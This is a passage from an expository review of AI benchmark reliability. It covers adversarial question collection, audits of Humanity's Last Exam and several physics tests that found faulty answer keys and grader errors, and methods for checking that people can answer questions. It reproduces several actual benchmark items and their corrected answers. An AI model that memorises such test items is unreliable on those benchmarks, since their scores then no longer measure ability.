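More rounds do not guarantee a better result. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error of the vote never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. As the mixture grows, each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of it. With ten equal parts and an ε of 1 percent, a model can be wrong on 10 percent of any one part and still meet the overall target. Later models can therefore fail on examples that earlier ones got right. This is a worst-case limit, so a particular project may do better.

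The result is more serious when some examples have randomly assigned labels. Like faulty questions, these examples make up a large share of a model's errors once it gets most of the others right. Shirali and colleagues prove that they can come to make up a substantial part of the training data when they are more common than the errors that training allows. Their theory does not include other people checking the examples. A check that removed the randomly labeled ones would restore the more favorable case, which is another reason to require that people can answer the questions.

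Shirali and colleagues also propose a design that reduces the error below the ε² limit. Developers run three rounds and combine the resulting models by a vote. Writers then look for the combined model's errors, which go into the data for another three rounds. After a third such group, the three combined models vote. The error falls to a multiple of ε³, which is much smaller than ε² when ε is small, but this takes nine rounds of model building in sequence. The researchers had hoped for ε⁴, since each level might have squared the error, but they prove that the design cannot guarantee that.

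To see whether the simple design stalls outside the worst case, they simulated it on a set of small photographs and on a dataset of natural language inference, using a program instead of human writers. The program kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to each new model's errors. In 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on the text, the error of the vote leveled off above zero. Runs that did badly early on tended to keep doing badly.

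The 20-round experiment does not contradict this, even though its retrained model kept producing better data well after the third round. In the theory, each round uncovers every error of the current model, but each round of the experiment added at most 550 statements, so 20 rounds may amount to only a few of the theory's. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because their validation scores were starting to level off.

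## Audits of expert questions kept because models failed them

Only a particle physicist can check an answer in particle physics, so collectors of expert questions may relax the rule that other people must be able to answer each question. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2025. Auditors' estimates of the share of faulty questions range from 15 to more than 40 percent, depending on the subject and on what they counted as a fault.

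### How a question got into the exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a set of questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each writer had to supply a question, a short answer that specialists would accept, and a detailed solution. The answer could not be easy to find online, but it could come from unpublished research.

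Several leading models tried each question before it could go to reviewers. The models had to fail exact-answer questions and do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice question with a wrong answer key may pass more easily than a hard question with a correct key. A capable model tends to avoid the option wrongly marked correct, but a model stumped by a hard question sometimes guesses the right answer.

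The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed. If 3 percent of the attempts were faulty and the models failed all of those, faulty questions would make up 16 percent of the 13,000, consistent with the probability argument.

The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they ranked highest and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Only a question that the models failed could earn anything, though the prizes did not reward difficulty alone. AdVQA, by contrast, paid its bonus only if two other people confirmed the model's error.

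HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organizers and reviewers approved the best questions. The two rounds reduced the 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions plus a private set.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Few graduate-level problems can be solved in five minutes, so a reviewer could often judge only whether a question looked clear and serious. For many accepted questions, only the writer had worked out the answer, so they were closer to claimed fooling questions than to validated ones.

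Among the first models tested on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8.0 percent. The organizers acknowledged that these scores were low partly by design, because they had tried to remove every question that models could answer.

### The dispute over biology and chemistry

The organizers expected some errors, and Scale AI offered the public a bounty for reporting major ones, excluding minor typos. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the bounty ran until March 21, 2025, and the organizers settled on the final 2,500 questions on April 3, after replacing flagged ones. Phan and colleagues also report a student audit that put disagreement with the answers at 15.4 percent for the exam as a whole.

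In July 2025, after this cleanup, the research organization FutureHouse reported a much higher figure for biology and chemistry. It compared HLE's answers in those subjects with the published literature, using AI analysis and human reviewers, and found that about 29 percent were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

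The organizers responded with a review of their own, which Phan and colleagues added to the September 2025 version of their paper. Several reviewers judged each question, and the question's author could answer their objections. The review found an error rate of about 18 percent. The rate would have been 25 percent if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question as wrong.

The counting rule therefore accounts for about 7 of the 11 points between the two results. A rule that counts every objection overstates the number of errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. If three reviewers each independently objected to 5 percent of sound questions by mistake, about 14 percent of sound questions would get at least one objection. Letting authors reply removes some of these false alarms. But authors have an interest in defending their questions and know the subject well enough to argue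 persuasively, so the 18 percent may be too low.

The two groups also defined errors somewhat differently. FutureHouse looked for published evidence against the answer, while the organizers asked whether reviewers still objected after hearing from the question's writer. An answer based on unpublished laboratory experience could therefore be an error by FutureHouse's definition but not by the organizers'. Even if that answer is right, a model that gives the published answer has not shown a weakness, because other specialists would probably give the published answer too. The rule that people must be able to answer would exclude such a question.

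An error rate of 18 percent matters little when the best models score below 10 percent but becomes a serious problem once they approach 80 percent. The organizers' longer-term response was HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they intended to keep updating.

### Repairing the whole exam

A group at the Chinese company Alibaba then tried to check all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe the procedure.

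1. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately.
2. Several models made repeated attempts at the question, and the team compared their answers with the key.
3. The team's own experts weighed this evidence. They accepted 668 questions without changes.
4. If a question seemed flawed but repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections that kept its original purpose. The team's experts chose or combined these, which produced 1,143 revised questions.
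5. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" group, with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one.

Many of the 1,143 questions were usable because only the written solution was flawed, which doesn't affect a model's score. The table shows five models' scores on the text-only questions, first on those where the team changed the question or the key and then on the full set.

| Model | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Full set, before | Full set, after |
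|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

These scores give a rough idea of how many questions or keys changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 on the full set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 26 percent of the set. Gemini, Claude and Grok's results give almost the same share. Some repairs only fixed notation, so not all of these questions had a wrong key, but the uncertain group probably contains more faults.

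After the repairs, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the full set. This may be because the exam kept questions that models had failed. Sound questions had to be hard for models to fail them, but models could also fail an easy question if its answer key was wrong, and they can answer it once the key is corrected.

A less flattering explanation is that the repairs moved the answer keys toward the models' answers. The team used the models' attempts to help decide which questions to examine, and some of the corrections came from models. Experts made the final decisions, but they had already seen the models' answers.

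One of the published repairs is itself open to dispute. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next words and a slower "target" model accepts or rejects them. The target accepts a word with probability

min(1, target's probability for the word ÷ draft's probability for the word)

The question was what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two roles use computing routines with different rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are identical in theory. The new answer is right for the algorithm, but an engineer who ran the check on real hardware might well see the original one. A clearer fix would have been to specify in the question whether it meant the theoretical rate or the rate measured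 on hardware.

Faulty answer keys also distorted the HLE organizers' finding that models often fail to recognize questions beyond their ability. The organizers based this on how confident models said they were in their answers. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that were marked wrong. On the full set, the error fell only from 45 to 36, so a large part of the overconfidence was real.

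Zhai and colleagues made the least progress in subjects where they found it hard to establish correctness. Of the questions they had not accepted at the first stage, they judged over 92 percent in mathematics to be properly stated, compared with 30 percent in physics, where they were uncertain about most of the rest.

### What physicists found

Two groups of physicists looked at the physics questions more closely in 2026. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether models can find errors in one another's reasoning. They selected 99 text-only HLE questions that had exact answers and required several steps of physical reasoning. Sixteen of the recorded answers were incorrect or physically impossible, and the group reported them to the organizers.

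Yeadon and colleagues also dropped 11 questions that were badly posed or had more than one defensible answer. One of these used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to how many loading cycles it survives. Solving it required a maximum number of cycles, which the question did not give. The answer key used ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. Fourteen of the questions they kept needed a corrected key, so at least 25 of the 99 had a fault.

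Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe an HLE question whose key is impossible on its face. One observer sees four stars, and the angle between every pair is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4. The recorded answer was −√2. But a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative, and the fraction can't be either.

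A short calculation gives the right answer. In special relativity, changing observers multiplies each 1 − cos θ by one factor for each of the two stars involved. These factors cancel in the ratio

[(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)] ÷ [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

because each star appears once above the line and once below it. The ratio is therefore the same for both observers. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the ratio is 1. For the second, this means that

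(1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°) ÷ (1 − cos 135°) = 1 ÷ (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

or about 0.59. GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer, and the grader marked it wrong. The writer's solution had the correct algebra and went wrong only in the final arithmetic. A reviewer who knew that the fraction can't be negative could have caught the error in well under five minutes.

### Faulty questions, faulty graders and real mistakes

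Ansari and colleagues examined this issue in an audit of six physics tests. On four of them, they had GPT-5.6-Sol answer the questions, then gave physicists only those it had missed. For HLE and PHYBench, a question counted as missed if the model failed it up to five times, while on the other two tests the model had one attempt. On the last two tests in the table, the physicists read every question they covered, including those the model had answered correctly.

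| Test | Questions read | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 missed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 missed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 missed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 missed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

A grader's mistake occurs when the question and key are sound and the model is right, but the program that compares the answers marks the model wrong. On one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P ÷ (3√6) and the key was √6P ÷ 18. The two are equal, but the program gave the answer no credit. Such mistakes don't reflect the quality of the questions, and a better grader can fix them.

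Of the 308 errors in the table, the physicists attributed 194 to the questions or answer keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. On HLE, they found at least 86 faulty questions among 202, or 43 percent. That is well above the share Yeadon and colleagues found, but the two groups examined different selections of questions. Ansari and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and questions that tested recall more than reasoning.

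The physics doctoral students who reviewed the HLE questions may also have been more lenient toward the model, because they could see its answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Either could make a question look worse than it was. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement. Even if the model was at fault in all 13 cases, at least 73 faulty questions would remain.

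Some of the model's genuine mistakes had little to do with difficult physics. One HLE question asked for the sum of three quantities. The model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead. In another question, the fragments of an exploding projectile could land at different times, but the model used a rule about their center of mass as if they all landed together. HLE's organizers were looking for errors like these, and there were few among the 98.

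### Tests that nobody screened against a model

Faulty questions are also common in tests that weren't built from questions models failed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys where they could and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

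Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 VQA v2 questions they sampled, or 59 percent. One asked whether a baby was wearing socks, which is impossible to tell from the photograph. They wanted questions that a reliable model should always get right, so they excluded any with several reasonable answers. The removals do not mean that most of VQA v2 is useless, since its scoring rule exists partly to handle such questions.

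In VQA v2 and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share that leading models reportedly got wrong, so the models must have received credit for some faulty questions. A model can match the answer key by choosing the same reading of an ambiguous question or by making the same mistake as the key. For example, one school arithmetic problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks for the number of bags, but the key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A model that treats it as an ordinary division problem will also answer 2.

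After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faults, some real weaknesses in the models became visible. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". The models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most people would say the coffee, but most of the models tested in early 2025 answered incorrectly. Nobody wrote that question against a live model. Researchers who assume that a benchmark's last few errors all come from bad questions can overlook the kind of gap between people and models that live-model collection is meant to find.

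The physics audit allows a rough comparison between questions that were screened against models and questions that were not. PRISM-Physics draws on existing exercises and exams. Its grader was so poor that it rejected 74 of 100 answers, so the physicists read most of the sample, and they found 26 faulty questions. On HLE they read only half of the questions and still found faults in 43 percent. Screening against models probably explains some of this difference, but HLE's questions are also newer and often harder, and students had not already worked through them.

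The statistics exams in *Beyond Accuracy* are a counterexample to the idea that questions models jointly fail are nearly always faulty. Among the questions that at most one of fifteen models got right, two had wrong answer keys, both in a high school exam. The researchers found none in a 40-question college test or in the eight multiple-choice questions of a doctoral exam.

Some of the other missed questions were simply hard. Others, in the high school exam, required the result of an earlier question. Students taking the whole exam could answer those, but the models could not, because they were given one question at a time.

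None of these statistics questions were chosen for an exam because models had failed them. The models also scored only 55 to 78 percent overall, so there were still sound questions for them to miss. For both reasons, a joint failure is weaker evidence of a faulty question here than on HLE. The study doesn't report how many questions the researchers had to check, so no rate can be calculated to compare with HLE's.

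### Reading only what the model missed

Auditors usually start with the questions that models miss, because faults are concentrated there and experts' time is expensive. This finds wrong answer keys efficiently, and the evidence against a particular key, as with the four stars, does not depend on how the auditor found it. But it gives a poor estimate of what a model's score should have been.

Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent when they removed the 86 questions their audit found faulty and retested the model on the other 116. The model had already answered 104 of those 116 correctly in the run used to choose questions for the audit. The physicists had attributed its failures on the other 12 to the grader or the model.

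Removing any 86 questions that a model always misses would raise its score by a similar amount. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers, which is 82 percent of the remaining 116. The higher score depends entirely on the physicists' judgment that the 86 questions were faulty and on the assumption that the 104 questions they did not read were sound, so it is not separate evidence that the model is good at physics.

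This method also favors the model whose failures the auditors read, whereas writing questions against a live model puts that model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6-Sol led Claude Fable 5 by a quarter of a point on the original questions and by 3 points on those that remained after the audit. Chance could explain a change that small, but a fairer audit would have used the failures of all the models in the comparison.

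An audit of only the questions a model fails can miss many faulty ones, as CMT-Benchmark shows. Physicists reviewed all 50 of its expert questions in condensed matter theory and found 30 faulty, of which they repaired 29 and removed one. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61 percent, equivalent to 30.5 correct answers. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 10.5 of those answers must have matched the answer keys of faulty questions. An audit limited to questions the model missed on every attempt would have overlooked at least 11 of the 30 faulty questions.

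The model scored 87.2 percent on the repaired set. This is better evidence of its ability than the HLE figure, because the physicists kept nearly every question regardless of how the model had done. They also had to outline their own approach to each question before reading the recorded solution. But only one reviewer handled each question, and reviewers could use AI tools, so a mistake shared by the reviewer and the model could have survived.

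On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the reported score rose from 32.3 to 87.5 percent, but repairs to the questions explain little of this. The test's official answers are not public, so the physicists who repaired the questions worked out their own. Graded against these answers, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6 percent on the original versions of the 56 questions they had covered. Most of the remaining difference must come from the answers, the grading or the choice of questions, and nobody outside the project can tell which without seeing the official answers.

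Vendrow and colleagues read every question that at least one of several models had missed, which reduced the problem. They describe their counts as a lower bound, since all the models might give the same wrong answer as the key or interpret an ambiguous question as its writer did. To find those faults, experts need to read some of the questions that models get right. For HLE physics, they could start with a random sample of the 104 questions that Ansari and colleagues left unread.

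## How question collections check that people can answer

Audits find faults after a benchmark is in use. Collectors can catch many of these faults earlier by having people check the questions. Some rely mainly on the writer, and some show a reviewer the question together with its answer. Others have a second person answer without seeing the answer key, or give the questions to a panel of new people and publish the panel's score.

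### The writer's word

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026. A contributor entered a question and its answer, and five models tried to solve the question. If more than three succeeded, the contributor could not submit it. Otherwise, the contributor had to write out a full solution. Up to that point, no other person had checked the answer.

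Requiring a written solution makes writers check their own work, and in several cases it exposed a mistake. But a writer who misunderstands a theorem can make the same mistake in the solution. Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies.

Later checks found faults that the writers had missed. All contributors could read one another's questions and the models' answers and solutions, and their discussions led to corrections, some of them major. A language model then flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three were dropped. During the evaluation runs, authors corrected four more answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. So at least seven of 103 submissions had to be dropped or given a new answer, even after contributors had been able to compare the questions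 with the models' answers.

Stump and colleagues note that this is not unusual. After an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a well-known set of 350 mathematics problems, the research group Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set.

### A reviewer who sees the answer

For *WorldBench* (2026), Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about varied images. They revised each question until at least one of three or four leading models got it wrong, replacing older models with newer ones during the project. The team then reviewed all the questions and their explanations several times for ambiguous wording and for more than one correct answer. Volunteers from outside the team audited 100 questions. The team drew general principles from the problems they found, and the coding agent Claude Code used these principles to review the whole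 set.

A reviewer who knows the intended answer can easily spot a typing error, a vague phrase or a second correct option, but a plausible wrong answer in the key is harder to catch. One WorldBench question asks for the orientation of the longest scratch on a pair of Crocs, and one option is "There is no scratch". Claude Opus 4.7 detected only a marbled color pattern. Nothing suggests that the answer key is wrong here, but a reviewer who is told that the scratch is diagonal may find a diagonal line in the pattern and accept it, while someone without that hint might see no scratch.

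Seeing the answer also makes it hard to judge how easy a question is, because the answer can then seem obvious. Yin and colleagues call their questions intuitive for people but report no human score. The best model scored 64.0 percent. That would show a large weakness if people scored 95 percent, but if they scored 70, much of the model's shortfall could come from disputed or very difficult questions.

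AdVQA's second stage had a similar limitation because its checkers saw the live model's answer. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to work out long solutions themselves.

### A second person who answers without the key

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid writers compared each question with four model responses, mostly from versions of GPT-4. A writer could keep the question if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered it without seeing the first answer, and judged whether it had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed.

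This check catches most careless mistakes in the answer key, because two people rarely give the same wrong name or date by chance. To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the team examined each one.

| Reason the answer was marked wrong | Number |
|---|---|
| The grader made a mistake | 15 |
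| The third person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third person misread a source | 6 |
| The question or key was faulty | 28 |

An estimated 3 percent of the questions were faulty. Some asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but it had been there in both 2014 and 2015.

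Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found a higher rate of faulty questions. They compared sources for 1,218 of the questions with the help of models that could search the web, and removed 145 (12 percent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. However, they used a different standard and had deliberately kept questions that three leading models all missed, which should contain more faults according to the probability argument.

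Two people can also make the same mistake if they read the same source. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions. Wei and colleagues required each question to have sources from at least two websites, but one website may have copied its facts from another.

A second answer also does not show whether the collection as a whole is good. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each may be sound, but together they give a lot of weight to one obscure kind of fact.

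The third person's score of 94.4 percent is not comparable with the models' scores, because the people could look up the answers, while SimpleQA is meant to test what a model remembers. Almost nobody knows from memory whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The human score shows that the answers can be found and that most of the answer keys are right, but not that the questions are easy for people answering from memory.

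### When a guess can confirm the key

On a yes/no question, a second person who guesses will match a wrong answer key half the time, so one extra answer is weak evidence that the key is right. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) collected several answers for many of its questions through a game. A player wrote a yes/no question or a claim, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The live model, RoBERTa, answered, and the player marked its answer right or wrong. Other players then answered independently, and could also choose "don't know" or "bad question".

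Each question in the final set had 2.3 of these checks on average. A small statistical model weighted the checks by each checker's record to produce the final answer. It also used RoBERTa's answer, so the answer key was not completely independent of the model under attack. On a sample the researchers labeled themselves, 92 percent of the answers that passed this step were right. After further filtering, they kept 14,343 of 144,682 questions.

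The points system gave players a reason to write fair questions, but the penalties were small. Players earned 5 points for beating the model, plus 8 for using two suggested phrases, and 3 for a question the model answered correctly. They lost 2 points if the final answer differed from theirs. A player who used both phrases and falsely marked the model wrong would still gain 11 points, unless the game also took back the original reward, which the published rules do not mention. Excluding unreliable players was probably a better safeguard, and only 351 of the 2,537 players contributed to the final set.

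Stronger enforcement also made questions easier for models. After Talmor and colleagues began sending players daily notices about their rejected questions and deducting 3 points for them, agreement between checkers and players rose by 4.8 percentage points. But the accuracy of Unicorn, a much larger model than RoBERTa, also rose, from 66 to almost 70 percent. Talmor and colleagues think players became reluctant to write questions that might be too hard for the checkers. Some of the lost difficulty may have come from faulty questions, and losing that part would be an improvement.

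The team also retrained RoBERTa five times during the game. Over that period, Unicorn's accuracy on new questions fell from 74 to 66 percent, so players seem to have responded to the stronger RoBERTa by writing harder questions. People scored 94.1 percent on the finished set, and Unicorn, the best model tested, scored 70.2.

### A score from new people

The most direct way to find out whether people can answer a set of questions is to have new people take the test. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) designed the questions in *GAIA* to be easy for people and did not select them with a live model. Their 466 tasks are simple to understand but can be tedious. In one, an assistant has to find the right page on a government website and copy the number of patients enrolled in a certain acne trial. Harder tasks involve more steps and tools.

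People scored 92 percent, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent. People typically needed 6 minutes for the simplest tasks and 17 for the most complex, so "simple" here means that an ordinary person can carry out the steps with some patience. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best system, running on Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8 percent on the 165 public questions. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better.

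*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tests whether models can recognize the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A program generated 2,200 four-choice questions, and four models tried them. The researchers then reviewed the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly. They regarded the 147 that all four had missed as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid. Two researchers had to agree that each question in the final set had one correct answer and that people could solve it.

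| Screening models that were right | Questions reviewed | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 (22%) |
| One of four | 256 | 77 (30%) |
| Two of four | 610 | 244 (40%) |

The more models had failed a question, the less likely it was to be kept. The probability argument predicts this, but there may be other reasons. The researchers also balanced the types of question, and they knew how many models had failed each question, which could have made them more suspicious of those that many models had failed.

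New participants then scored 35.35 percent on the 354 finished questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 14 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 83.90 percent. It would be unlikely to match so many answer keys if most of them were wrong, so the questions are probably sound but hard for people without architectural training. Participants earned the same amount regardless of their score, and Parikh and García del Castillo y López acknowledge that some may not have given the questions close attention. Even so, two researchers' judgment that people can solve a question is poor evidence that ordinary people will.

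For *AUDITA* (2026), Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues assembled 9,690 questions about audio clips, mostly from online trivia, without using a live model. Members of quiz communities answered 32.13 percent correctly when they produced the answer themselves and 60.16 percent when they chose from four options. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 17.02 and 39.18 percent.

People therefore did better than the models but did not find the questions easy. They scored higher on multiple choice, which suggests that they often recognized an answer they could not recall. Kabir and colleagues also graded typed answers strictly, so naming a cover version instead of the original recording could count as an error. Failed recall and strict grading explain many of the misses better than faulty questions do.

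However, the panel gives little information about individual questions. It made 1,517 guesses, so at least 84 percent of the questions had no human answer. Each ARCH-B question had 16 to 18 human answers.

The average model scored 15.65 percent on the multiple-choice version of AUDITA, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that sound plausible. Invalid answers could be another cause. In ARCH-B, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a valid answer only 24 percent of the time and scored 17.5 percent. If something similar happened in AUDITA, part of the gap between people and models comes from invalid answers rather than from hearing.

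### How the failure threshold affects the need for checking

The number of models that must fail a question also determines how much work is left for the human check. Suppose 5 percent of draft questions are faulty and every model fails those, while each model independently fails 20 percent of the sound questions.

| Rule for keeping a question | Sound questions kept | Faulty share of the questions kept |
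|---|---|---|
| At least one of four models fails | 59% | 8% |
| At least two of five fail | 26% | 17% |
| At least two of four fail | 18% | 23% |
| All four fail | 0.2% | 97% |

The last figure is too high for real models because they often fail the same sound questions. Even so, a collector who requires every model to fail needs a much stricter human check than one who requires a single failure.

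A lenient rule can admit questions that only the weakest models get wrong. Among ARCH-B's four screening models, GPT-4.1 scored 78 percent on the finished set and Pixtral Large scored 33 percent. Many of the questions probably qualified because the weaker models missed them.

| Collection | Live or screening models | Failure threshold | Human check | Human score | Best model score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
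| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | RoBERTa, retrained five times | None, but points for beating it | Other players answer independently | 94.1% | 70.2% (2022) |
| SimpleQA | Four, mostly GPT-4 versions | At least one wrong | Second person answers without the key | 94.4%, with web access | 55.1 (2025) |
| GAIA | None | None | People attempt the tasks | 92% | 64.8% on the public part (2025) |
| WorldBench | Three or four leading models | At least one wrong | Team review and an outside audit of 100 questions | Missing | 64.0% (2026) |
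| Benchmarks in Leipzig | Five leading models | At most three right | Writer's solution, then colleagues who see the question and the models' answers | Missing | 91% (September 2026) |
| ARCH-B | Four models | At most two right | Two reviewers, then a new panel | 35.4% | 83.9% (2026) |
| AUDITA | None | None | New panel on a small part | 32.1% typed, 60.2% multiple choice | 17.0% typed, 39.2% multiple choice (2026) |

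SimpleQA's model score is an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on only those the model answered. The scores from 2022 and 2025 are out of date. AUDITA's score is from 2026, but it is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already an older model by then.

Only CommonsenseQA 2.0 and GAIA combine a high human score with a much lower model score, and GAIA did so without a live model. WorldBench may too, but this is impossible to tell without a human score.

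### Questions that few people can answer

A panel of ordinary people could not check the Leipzig questions, and even mathematicians would have trouble outside their own specialties. Models' answers provide some evidence instead. By the end of September 2026, models had solved all but one of the 100 questions, up from 59 after the first attempts in May. Most of the answers are hard to guess, so when a model reaches the recorded answer, that answer is probably right. This evidence is weaker for the three answers that authors had changed to match a model's.

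Models can confirm that questions are sound only after those questions have stopped being hard for them. A collector who wants to test the strongest models on questions that people can barely follow therefore needs another way to check that the questions are sound.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a five-step procedure in which models write and criticize the questions and people settle only specific disputes.

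1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and the answer. A single objection that the judges uphold is enough to remove the question.
3. If the question survives, another model answers it.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or objects to it. It may object that the answer is wrong or that it omits steps needed to check it, and it must point to the specific problem.
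5. The two models can debate the objection, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide.

The answering model wins if it gives an answer and the judges uphold no objection to it. Otherwise, the writing model wins. There is no separate answer key, so an answer counts as correct if no critic has shown a fault in it that the judges accept.

The proposal requires that people can check an alleged mistake, instead of requiring that they can answer the question. Checking still takes some understanding, but much less than the full solution. For example, a judge who could not solve the question about four stars in Humanity's Last Exam could still check the objection that its recorded answer is negative, while the fraction it asks for cannot be.

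It also estimates difficulty from the record of which answers survived, rather than from anyone's judgment, using the item response formula with discriminability fixed at 1. Marro and colleagues split a question's difficulty into the usual difficulty of questions by the model that wrote it and how far this question differs from that. This lets them rank models both as answerers and as writers.

In a test of the method, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 mathematics questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. People with graduate degrees spent about 90 hours judging the disputed cases. The resulting ranking of answerers agreed well with results from three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). When individual models replaced the human judges, even GPT-3.5 produced nearly the same ranking. This is encouraging, but the models differed so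 much in ability that a fairly crude judge could probably have ranked them roughly correctly.

A comparison with GPT-5.4, whose judgments the researchers treated as a proxy for the truth, gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88 to 96 percent of the critiques, depending on which model wrote them, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16 to 99 percent. Spotting a mistake was apparently much easier for the models than avoiding one. But the human judges could also use language models for help, so neither their verdicts nor GPT-5.4's were completely independent of AI.

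A wrong answer can survive if every critic misses the same mistake. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs, or 4 percent, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 percent for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 percent for pairs of leading models. But leading models can also give the same wrong answer, as the test writers and most of the strong students apparently did with the joined pyramids.

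The method also depends on mistakes that someone can point to and others can check, such as a faulty line of algebra or a claim refuted by a counterexample. Marro and colleagues tested it only in mathematics and caution against using it where correctness is more subjective. It ranks models against one another but doesn't measure a gap between people and models, because no person takes the test. A stronger critic may also later overturn an answer that counted as correct.
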